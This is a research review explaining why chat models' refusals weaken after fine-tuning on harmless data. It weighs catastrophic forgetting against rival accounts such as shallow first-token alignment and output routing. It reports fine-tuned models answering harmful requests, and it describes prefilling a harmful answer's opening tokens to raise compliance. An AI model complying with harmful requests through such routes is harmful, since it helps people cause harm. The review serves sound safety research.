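# Catastrophic forgetting as an explanation for safety loss after benign fine-tuning

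## What happens to refusals when a model is fine-tuned on harmless data

Companies that release chat models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for malware or help with fraud. Other people often train the released model further on their own data to make it better at a particular job. This further training, called fine-tuning, tends to weaken the refusals, and can do so even when the data contain nothing harmful. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give a simple case in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for instructions on robbing a bank, and it refused. They then trained it briefly on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. Nothing in the examples suggests that robbing banks is acceptable, but when they asked again, the model's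 reply began with "1. Plan the heist".

One proposed explanation is catastrophic forgetting, a large fall in performance on an earlier task caused by training on a later one. The idea comes from neural network research of the late 1980s. On this account, the model learned to refuse during earlier training, and later training that didn't include refusals overwrote that ability. A developer would then have to teach the model to refuse again, whereas a narrower repair might be enough if the model still recognises harmful requests but fails to act on that.

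### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this objective differs from what developers want, which is an assistant that follows instructions helpfully, truthfully and harmlessly. Learning to continue text does not specifically train a model to decline requests.

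Developers close the gap with post-training. In instruction tuning, they train the model on instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same sort of comparison with a simpler training procedure. In safety post-training, the example answer to a harmful request is a refusal, or the comparison ranks a refusal above a harmful answer. Meta built the safeguards of Llama-2-7b-Chat with instruction tuning and repeated rounds of RLHF on safety data. A model that refuses harmful requests because of this training is an aligned model.

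Fine-tuning by a user adds one more stage of training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) represents the sequence as three sets of weights: $\theta_0$ after pretraining, $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ after safety training, and $\theta^*$ after training on the user's data. The user wants $\theta^*$ to do the new task well and to refuse about as well as $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ did.

### What fine-tuning optimises

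The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers. Each example has a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions to the model), a user message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$. Starting from the aligned weights, training looks for weights $\theta$ that make this loss small:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\, \theta)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the whole target answer, which is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the example answers. Each training step uses a small batch of examples to compute which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss on them, then moves each weight slightly in that direction. One pass through all the data is an epoch.

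The sum includes only the $m$ new examples. If none of them is a refusal, no term in the loss measures whether the model still refuses. The loss can therefore keep falling while refusals disappear, though the formula doesn't imply that they will.

Benign fine-tuning here means further training of an aligned model on data with no harmful content and no intent to weaken safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also requires that the data contain no demonstrations of refusal. Ordinary instruction datasets include some. Before their experiments, Qi and colleagues searched for telltale phrases and removed 1,902 safety-related examples from the roughly 52,000 in Alpaca. They also removed 387 from the roughly 15,000 in Dolly, a dataset written by employees of the software company Databricks.

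Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is cheaper and very common. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with

$$W' = W + BA$$

up to a scaling constant. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank (the width of the thin matrices) is 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million. One might hope that keeping $W$ intact keeps the refusals intact too. But the model's answers depend on the sum, and a small addition can change them a good deal.

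### How researchers measure the loss

The main measure is harmful compliance, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. Most papers call it the attack success rate (ASR), even where nobody is attacking anything. For a set $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful requests,

$$\text{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge labels the answer to } x \text{ unsafe}\big]$$

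where the bracket counts as 1 if the judge labels the answer unsafe and 0 otherwise. Much depends on the judge. The cheapest kind is a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry": an answer that contains one counts as a refusal, and every other answer counts as harmful. Qi and colleagues show how this goes wrong in both directions. One model, asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, wrote an article explaining that the evidence shows no link, and the phrase list counted it as harmful. Another answer gave real advice on smuggling but contained the word "illegal", so the list counted it as a refusal.

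Errors in counting refusals by phrase matching matter more because they change after fine-tuning, which also alters a model's style. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that phrase matching undercounts the refusals of fine-tuned models, by an amount that varies with the model's wording. Its experiments therefore use a second language model as the judge, as most recent work does.

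Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 to score the answers. They gave it the developer's usage policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide, and it returned a score from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that score 5. People also scored 400 answers. With scores reduced to harmful or not harmful, agreement between GPT-4 and the human raters was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

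Even a good automatic judge can exaggerate the increase in harmful answers after fine-tuning. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual model on harmless instructions and scored its answers with a guard model, which classifies answers as safe or unsafe. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from before and after fine-tuning, without knowing which were which. Each found more harmful answers after fine-tuning, but the increase was only about 40% to 75% as large as the one the guard measured. The share of Korean answers to harmless prompts that the guard flagged also rose by 5.5 percentage points after fine-tuning, so part of the change it detected was probably in the style of the answers.

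A model that refuses everything scores a perfect zero on harmful compliance, so careful studies also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, usually ones that look harmful. A typical example is a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. XSTest, a common test set, has 250 safe prompts of this sort. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Hard-1k portion of another set, OR-Bench, and reports the result separately from refusals of harmful requests, so that a model gets no safety credit for refusing harmless ones.

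### The 2023 result

Qi and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in October 2023. Much of their paper concerns deliberate attacks, but in one set of experiments they imitated a customer with no bad intentions by training two aligned models for one epoch on ordinary public datasets. For Llama-2-7b-Chat they followed Meta's official recipe, with full fine-tuning, a batch size of 128 and a learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. For GPT-3.5 Turbo they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where they controlled only the number of epochs. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from the two companies' lists of prohibited uses.

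| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

A model's starting rate differs slightly between datasets because each dataset comes with its own system prompt. Qi and colleagues used each dataset's prompt both before and after training, so the prompt cannot explain the rise.

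The rates rose in every case, though most harmful requests still did not get a fully compliant answer. Training on 100 openly harmful examples raised the rates far more, to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. The measured rate also depends on the test. The Alpaca-trained Llama-2 model complied with 16.1% of the paper's own requests, but with only 5.2% of those in AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, when phrase matching was used to judge the answers. Both figures are up from almost zero, but comparing either one with a number from another paper could easily mislead.

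LoRA did not prevent the loss. Llama-2-7b-Chat reached 25.2% after fine-tuning on Alpaca with LoRA, higher than with full fine-tuning. This does not show that LoRA is more dangerous, because the LoRA run also used a learning rate five times as high and a much smaller batch. In separate runs, Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss worse.

Benign fine-tuning weakened refusals unevenly. Requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the easiest to get answered afterward, in both models and on all the datasets. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered some categories more thoroughly than others, or that the pretraining text was uneven. General ability also declined after training on Alpaca, with GPT-3.5 Turbo falling from 8.00 to 6.68 on MT-Bench, a test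 scored from 1 to 10. The model could have lost some of what post-training had taught it, but it could equally have learned to imitate weaker answers, since an older OpenAI model had written the Alpaca data.

Qi and colleagues offered two possible causes: catastrophic forgetting of the initial safety training, and a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Post-training strikes a balance between answering and refusing, and fine-tuning on a dataset in which every request gets a helpful answer may push the model towards answering. In this second explanation, the model learns compliance from the new data, whereas under forgetting, refusals fade because the model no longer practises them, even if the new data don't favour compliance. Qi and colleagues tested neither explanation, and we would expect a rise in the harmfulness rate after training on Alpaca under both.

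### Where the idea of catastrophic forgetting comes from

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, in networks that were tiny by present standards. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts their simplest example. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that include the number one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it got all of them right, and then on the 17 sums that include two. Its accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn one list and then another also forget some of the first, but gradually.

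Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in models of human memory. French traces the problem to the network's use of a single set of weights to store everything. This makes such networks useful because they can generalise from one case to similar ones, but it also means that adjusting the weights for a new case disturbs the old ones. He pictures learning as movement through a space of possible weights. Training on a second task moves the network from a point that works for the first task to one that works for the second but may be useless for the first.

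The modern reference is Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, from the AI company DeepMind. They put the cause in one line: the weights that matter for task A change to meet the objectives of task B. If a developer mixes data from both tasks throughout training, forgetting does not occur, because the weights have to serve both at once. Where mixing is impractical, they propose adding a penalty to $L_B$, the loss for the new task:

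$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\, d_i^2$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance that weight $i$ has moved from its value at the end of task A. The factor $F_i$ estimates how much task A depends on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts overall. They tested this on handwritten digits, with each new task scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way. With plain training, performance on the earlier tasks fell and kept falling as training continued. A penalty of equal strength on every weight preserved the first task better but left the network unable to learn the second properly. The weighted penalty let the network learn the new task while retaining the old one.

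In the parallel with chat models, safety training is task A, the customer's data are task B, and ordinary fine-tuning minimises $L_B$ alone. Newer models still lose refusals this way. Cao and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, including the 2025 releases Qwen3 and Gemma-3, and harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. In Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model from 2026, Nikkumbh and colleagues saw the share of Korean answers flagged by their guard model rise from 5.2% to 17.9%, but detected no change in English.

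## The forgetting explanation and what it predicts

Continual learning is the study of how to train one model on a sequence of tasks without losing the earlier ones. *Unforgotten Safety* applies it to refusals by treating safety training as task one and the user's data as task two. If $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the model's loss on refusal examples, the aim is to learn the second task while keeping

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*) \approx L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

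The experiments follow this scheme. They first teach pretrained models refusal with 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tune the models on school maths, film-review sentiment or Python code.

The forgetting explanation requires few assumptions. Refusals would fade for the same reason as any other skill that a network is no longer trained on, which would also explain why fine-tuning on harmless data is enough to weaken them. The explanation also fits the finding that methods researchers had developed to prevent forgetting in other networks kept harmful compliance well below the level that ordinary fine-tuning produced.

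Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, also consider safety loss from benign tasks a case of catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses the same framing and adds an explicit constraint that training should lower the task loss while keeping a measure of safety drift below a set tolerance. When the user's data include harmful examples, *Unforgotten Safety* counts the conflict between those examples and the earlier training as a threat in addition to forgetting.

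### Three claims that share a name

People who attribute the loss of refusals to forgetting may be making any of three claims, and evidence against one may not be evidence against the others.

The weakest version of the forgetting explanation only describes an increase in the loss on refusal data after fine-tuning. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2020) defines forgetting this way, as the loss on the first task after training on the second minus the loss on it before. By that definition, a model whose refusals have weakened has almost certainly forgotten something, whatever the cause, and supporters of rival explanations can agree. But a higher loss doesn't always mean more harmful compliance, because the loss also rises when a model becomes less likely to produce the exact wording of the stored refusals but still refuses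 in other words.

A stronger claim is that fine-tuning changes some weights that also support refusal, and because the data contain no refusals, no opposing gradient pulls those weights back. The harm to refusals is then a by-product, and any other skill that depends on those weights would also suffer if the new data didn't exercise it. This explanation would be wrong if the user's data were actively teaching the model to comply, even if $L_{\text{safe}}$ rose by the same amount.

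The strongest claim is that fine-tuning erases the information behind the behaviour from the model. Cao and colleagues mean something like this when they take forgetting to predict that a model's internal states will stop separating harmful requests from harmless ones. The argument in *Unforgotten Safety* requires only the mechanism of forgetting, not erasure. Two groups can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model has "forgotten" how to refuse.

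Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that a model can forget without its knowledge being erased. They trained a new language model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the facts were gone, they briefly retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half, whose answers the retraining could not have supplied. Accuracy on that other half returned to nearly 100% when they retrained the model from step 150, and to 96% when they retrained it from the end of the training on new people.

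The model still stored the facts but could no longer produce them on request. The parallel with refusal is loose, because refusal is a behaviour rather than a fact. The closest counterpart to a stored fact is probably the model's recognition that a request is harmful.

### Estimating the cost of drift

Mirzadeh and colleagues derive how much a given change in the weights should cost the earlier task. For refusals, let $\Delta = \theta^* - \theta_{\text{safe}}$ be the change that fine-tuning makes. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there:

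$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_{\text{safe}} + \Delta) \approx L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_{\text{safe}}) + g^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$$

The vector $g$ is the slope of the safety loss at the aligned weights. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives and describes how sharply the loss bends in each direction. At a minimum the slope is zero. If safety training ended near one, the middle term drops out and leaves the second-order estimate:

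$$\text{rise in } L_{\text{safe}} \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2$$

The sum is the same quantity split by direction, where $\lambda_i$ is the curvature along direction $i$ and $c_i$ is how far the weights moved along it. Movement in a flat direction barely raises the loss, but the same movement in a sharply curved direction can raise it severely. Doubling $\Delta$ quadruples the increase in loss. The increase cannot exceed half the largest curvature times the squared length of $\Delta$, and it reaches that limit only if all the movement lies along the sharpest direction.

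Kirkpatrick and colleagues add a simplified form of this estimate to the new task's loss as a penalty. Their factor $F_i$, the Fisher information, equals the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, and they ignore interactions between weights. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the role of curvature by changing how they trained small digit classifiers on the first task. Settings that favour wide, flat minima cut the forgetting score from 19.4 to 4.8, with the second task's training settings unchanged.

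Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, apply the estimate to safety training in a language model. They check that the model is reasonably near a minimum by inspecting the training loss and the size of the gradient updates. They also measure curvature to see whether safety tasks end in sharper minima than other tasks. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, reach the same quadratic form from a stronger assumption, that the aligned model already gives the ideal distribution of answers for each safety skill. They call this assumption idealised and say their main results hold under weaker conditions.

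This assumption may not hold for a released chat model. Post-training teaches helpfulness and refusal together, so the model may be near a minimum of the combined loss but not at a minimum of the refusal loss. At the combined minimum, the gradients of the helpfulness and refusal losses cancel, but neither has to be zero. User data that pull the model toward helpfulness would then raise the refusal loss through the $g^{\top}\Delta$ term, in proportion to the change in the weights and regardless of curvature. This term would account for the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness that Qi and colleagues suggested as an alternative cause.

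The estimate also requires the weights to stay close to their starting values. *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) lists this as one of two assumptions on which much of the field relies, the other being that training ends near a minimum. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad when the weights move far, and *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) limits its own version to a single step or a short stretch of training. Curvature may still be informative after larger movements. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) finds that sharper minima go with more forgetting even in networks whose weights move too far for the bound to be meaningful. For a long fine-tuning run, the formula is therefore more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting the size of the loss.

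### A toy example with one weight

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a model has a single weight, $a$, and safety training has left it at 0. The safety loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 100\,a^2$, so its curvature is 100. The user's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, which is lowest at $a = 1$ and has a curvature of only 1. Fine-tuning with some replay, meaning that refusal examples are part of the training data, minimises

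$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 + r \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 100\,a^2$$

where $r$ is the weight on the refusal examples. Setting the derivative to zero gives $a = 1/(1+100r)$.

| Weight on replay, $r$ | Final $a$ | Safety loss | User's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 1.4 | 0.35 |

Without replay, nothing opposes the move to $a = 1$, and the safety loss rises from 0 to 50. Replaying refusals with a weight of 0.01 prevents three quarters of that rise, and a weight of 0.05 prevents about 97%. Such small weights are enough because the opposing force is proportional to the replay weight times the curvature, and the curvature is large.

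In this example, replay also limits how well the model learns the user's task. The user's loss was 0.5 before fine-tuning, and at $r = 0.05$ the model makes less than a third of the possible improvement because one weight has to serve both tasks. In a direction where the safety loss has a curvature of 1 instead of 100, the same replay would let the weight move to 0.95, almost all the way to the user's optimum. A large model has many such directions, so replay could in principle restrict the few weight changes that damage refusals while barely limiting the rest.

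### Why drift would reach the refusals

The weights of a large model can change in so many directions that a random change should miss the sensitive ones. Springer and colleagues prove a version of this. For a random change of length $\eta$ to $n$ weights, the expected damage is about $\eta^2/2$ times the average curvature over all $n$ directions. If refusals depended on 1,000 directions in a model with eight billion weights, only about one eight-millionth of a random change's squared length would lie in those directions. The forgetting explanation therefore needs a reason why fine-tuning would move the weights in the directions that matter for refusal.

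In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on one task and then another, and compared the weight change from the second task with random changes. Nearly 10% of the change from training, by squared length, lay along the 0.06% of directions in which the old task's loss curves most sharply. This held even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. Random changes caused almost no forgetting, and the overlap with these sharp directions multiplied the damage roughly a thousandfold.

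Peng and colleagues argue that training on the first task leaves weight matrices that act strongly in only a few directions. The old task's sensitive directions and the new task's gradients both depend on those matrices, so both are confined to the same small region. They proved this for simplified networks without nonlinear steps, and their measurements come from networks far smaller than a chat model.

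Springer and colleagues propose another route, in which training can turn towards the sensitive directions even if the first updates avoid them entirely, because the gradient changes as the weights move. The distance travelled along those directions then grows with the square of training time $t$. Damage grows with the square of that distance, so early in training it grows at least as fast as $t^4$, and doubling the training time would multiply that minimum damage by 16. If the updates point into the sensitive directions from the start, damage grows with $t^2$.

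Measurements in *When Safety Routing Breaks* only partly fit the forgetting explanation. Before alignment, curvature was more concentrated for refusals than for science questions, with the sharpest direction accounting for 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for science questions. But alignment lowered the peak curvature for refusals roughly a hundredfold in most layers. According to the second-order estimate, this should have made refusals robust to fine-tuning, yet fine-tuning on 100 benign examples could raise harmful compliance to as much as 85.7%. Part of the drop in curvature may come from the method, which computes curvature from the gradients on refusal examples, and those gradients shrink once the model fits the examples well. Fine-tuning also raised the curvature again in the last layers, by a factor of 11 in the final one, whereas the estimate assumes that curvature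 stays fixed.

Curvature left by the first task cannot fully explain forgetting. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) finds that forgetting varies widely with the choice of second task even when the first is held constant. The estimate allows for this, since $\Delta$ depends on the new data.

### What should be true if refusals are forgotten

The seven predictions below concern the mechanism or erasure. None of them tests the description, because a rise in the loss on refusal data is enough to establish it.

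- Late and brief learning should matter. A model should lose more of its safety training when an ordinary task follows it than it loses of the ordinary task when the order is reversed, and longer safety training should last better. This tests the mechanism, although the estimate has no term for when a skill was learned. Lateness can count only indirectly, because user data keep exercising general language ability but not refusal, or because brief training stops at a sharper point.

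- Comparable late skills should fade too. If refusal has no special weakness, other products of post-training that the user's data don't exercise should decline alongside it. Farn and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct became worse at following precise instructions after fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, as the mechanism would lead one to expect. A collapse of refusals alone would point to something particular about refusals.

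- Replay should protect. A small share of refusals in the training data should prevent most of the loss, as in the toy example. This is a test of the mechanism, but a lenient one. Refusal examples would also help if the user's data were teaching compliance, because they would teach the opposite.

- The model should no longer recognise harmful requests. Only erasure requires this. The test is whether a classifier that could tell harmful from harmless requests by the aligned model's internal states still can after fine-tuning. If it can, erasure of that distinction is wrong and the mechanism may still be right.

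- Relearning should be fast if the information has survived, and about as slow as the original learning if it has not, so this also tests erasure. Speed alone proves little. In the toy example, with a learning rate of 0.01, the user's data need 69 steps to move the weight halfway to 1, while a single step on refusals brings it all the way back from 1 to 0. The return is quick because the safety loss is steep, and it would have been equally quick the first time. The informative figure is the relearning savings, meaning how much less training the behaviour needs the second time.

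- Damage should grow with drift. Along a fixed direction the loss should rise with the square of the distance the weights have moved, so more steps and higher learning rates should generally do more harm. This tests the mechanism in its most quantitative form. It doesn't imply that equal distances do equal damage, because two datasets can push the weights in different directions.

- Larger models should lose less, if larger models forget less. This tests the mechanism only weakly, since model size does not appear in the estimate except through the curvature and the weight change. The condition is itself in doubt: Farn and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models seemed to forget more.

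## Rival explanations and where they part from forgetting

A test counts in favour of forgetting only if some other explanation predicts a different result. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) lists two other explanations, the brittleness of alignment training and the resistance of the original pretrained model to alignment. Both are close to forgetting and hard to test separately from it. Four more specific explanations attribute the safety loss to a fault in how the model turns recognition of harm into refusal, training data that teach it to answer, careless optimisation, and the curvature of the user's own loss function.

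### Output routing

*When Safety Routing Breaks* starts from the premise that a model learns to recognize harmful content during pretraining, because the text contains plenty of it. Safety training then only has to connect that recognition to a refusal, and output routing is the late computation that makes the connection. On this account, fine-tuning disturbs the connection, mostly in the last layers, and leaves the recognition intact.

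This would explain how 100 harmless examples can do so much damage, since fine-tuning would only have to disrupt one late step, not erase a concept. It would also explain why refusals might return quickly. The direct evidence comes from models' internal states. Cao and colleagues could still use these to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in all 138 of their fine-tuned models, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* restored most of the preference for refusing by copying in the aligned model's final-layer state. Cao and colleagues also review older findings that fit this explanation. Fine-tuning BERT, an earlier language model, mainly changed its upper layers and preserved the linguistic information it already held. DPO trained another model to bypass the internal directions associated with toxic text without removing them.

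The routing explanation clearly contradicts the claim that fine-tuning erases the model's ability to recognise harm, but it is less clear that it contradicts forgetting more broadly. Cao and colleagues note that harmfulness can already be read from the internal states of pretrained models with no safety training. The recognition that survives fine-tuning may therefore come from pretraining, so a model could lose everything safety training added and still recognise harm. If ordinary weight updates overwrite the connection between recognising harm and refusing because fine-tuning on the new data never uses it, then forgetting explains why the routing fails. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, and leave open why harmless data change the model's state just before it answers.

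### Refusal in the first few tokens

A related argument concerns where in the answer safety training has its effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that it mostly changes the first few tokens. Take a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$, and split off its first token $h_1$:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

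Training can bring this product close to zero by shrinking the first factor alone, even if the model would still readily finish the answer once it had begun. Ordinary safety training does little to prevent this. People don't write training examples that start to comply and then refuse. RLHF scores the model's own answers, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that could lower its score.

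Released models open their refusals in very uniform ways. On the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 study, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Such an opening is also nearly enough by itself to prevent harmful answers, even in a model without safety training. The pretrained version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the pretrained Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

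The per-token evidence compares an aligned model with its pretrained version. Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer $y$ to each request and, at every position $k$, gave both models the answer up to that point. They then measured how far apart the two models' predictions for the next token were:

$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

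This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. In both the Llama and Gemma families, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later. A little way into a harmful answer, the aligned model predicted much the same continuation as a model with no safety training. Consistent with this, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first forty.

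To see how harmless data might disturb these openings, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on dialogue summaries and, separately, on turning questions into database queries. The gradients were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. The chat model had learned to begin its replies to harmless requests with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the new examples went straight to the answer. Correcting that habit takes large updates, which may also disrupt the openings of refusals. Harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 22.1% within ten steps on the summaries, and to 13.6% on the database queries. After more than 600 steps it had reached only 25.5% and 14.9%. Qi and colleagues describe the suspected side effect as over-generalisation or catastrophic forgetting, so shallow alignment would help explain why refusals are easy to forget, and they don't present it as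 an alternative to forgetting.

The experiment on pretrained models seems to weaken one piece of evidence for routing. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, starting a fine-tuned Llama model's answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1%, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version with less safety training. The paper takes this as a sign that safety-relevant representations survived, since a fixed phrase adds no safety knowledge. But a refusing opening works almost as well on a model that never had safety training, because an apology naturally leads to more apology.

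If shallowness is the problem, deeper alignment should survive fine-tuning better. Qi and colleagues used 256 harmful requests to train Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal even after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. After fine-tuning on the dialogue summaries, this model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests, compared with 23.4% for the original. However, half of the added safety examples were ordinary refusals with no harmful opening, so extra safety practice could account for part of the gain. The depth of alignment also seems to depend on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a staged form of training suppressed unsafe answers about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between tokens 20 and 100.

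Even a shallowly aligned model may detect harm well into its own answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reinserted the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn partway through harmful answers. The model's internal signal of harm was strong at those tokens and much weaker in the generated text, as expected if the model detects harm throughout but acts on it mainly at the start of an answer.

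### Opposing training

Forgetting treats the loss of refusals as a by-product. The opposing-training account holds that some harmless examples directly teach the model not to refuse. A single training step of size $\eta$ on example $i$, whose gradient is $g_i$, changes the safety loss by roughly

$$-\eta\, g^{\top} g_i$$

where $g$ is again the slope of the safety loss. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, this is positive, and learning the example makes refusals less likely straight away.

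*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a harmless example could weaken refusal. Suppose the aligned model wrongly refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, and the user's data include that question with an ordinary answer. Training then replaces a refusal with an answer, which is the same change that harmful data would teach, but on a harmless request. The effect on safety depends on how widely the model generalises this change. It might learn only to answer one kind of question about computers, or it might learn to refuse less in general.

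Wang and colleagues found that the change carried over to harmful requests when it was large and the model could not learn it from a superficial cue in the wording. Ordinary instruction data did little damage in their experiments, as this account would predict for requests the model already answers. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only 2% of the 100 Alpaca examples that an earlier study had identified as especially damaging. To explain that damage, the account would have to count examples as opposition if they lower the model's tendency to refuse, even when the model would not have refused those examples.

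A broader version of the opposing-training explanation rests on the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Data in which every request gets a helpful answer strengthen only helpfulness. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of refusals to a general rise in compliance. Every training example contributes a little to that rise, and some contribute much more. They also find that the fine-tuned model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, so their account combines opposing training with routing.

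If safety loss comes mainly from data that oppose refusal, a dataset that never does so should do little harm, however long the training. Forgetting instead predicts some loss from any data that move the relevant weights. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that examples chosen for low conflict with safety still caused heavy losses, which is evidence against opposition as the main cause.

### Poor optimisation

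Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, question whether fine-tuning has to reduce safety. They describe the aligned weights as lying in a "safety basin", a smooth region of weight space where the model keeps refusing harmful requests. The large steps of a high learning rate or the noisy steps of a small batch can carry the weights out of this basin. With gentler training, the model could learn the same task and stay inside it. By changing such settings, they cut harmful compliance from about 16% to about 5% with similar task performance.

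A check in the appendix to the 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues supports this account, although they ran it for another purpose. Their main remedy was a training loss that restrains changes to the first five tokens. It reduced harmful compliance after training on dialogue summaries from 23.4% to 3.2%. Those runs also used a warmup, in which the learning rate starts low and rises over the first ten steps. Separating the two gives a different picture:

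| Training on dialogue summaries | Harmful compliance | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 23.4% | 51.7% |
| Ordinary loss with warmup | 3.8% | 51.9% |
| Restrained loss | 23.1% | 50.2% |
| Restrained loss with warmup | 3.2% | 50.1% |

For this dataset, almost all of the protection came from the ten warmup steps at the start. On the database queries, warmup and the restrained loss each worked alone. Warmup had no effect when the training data were openly harmful, and compliance stayed near 89%. These results suggest that a good part of the safety loss in some benign experiments comes from early updates that are too large, and could have been avoided without hurting task performance.

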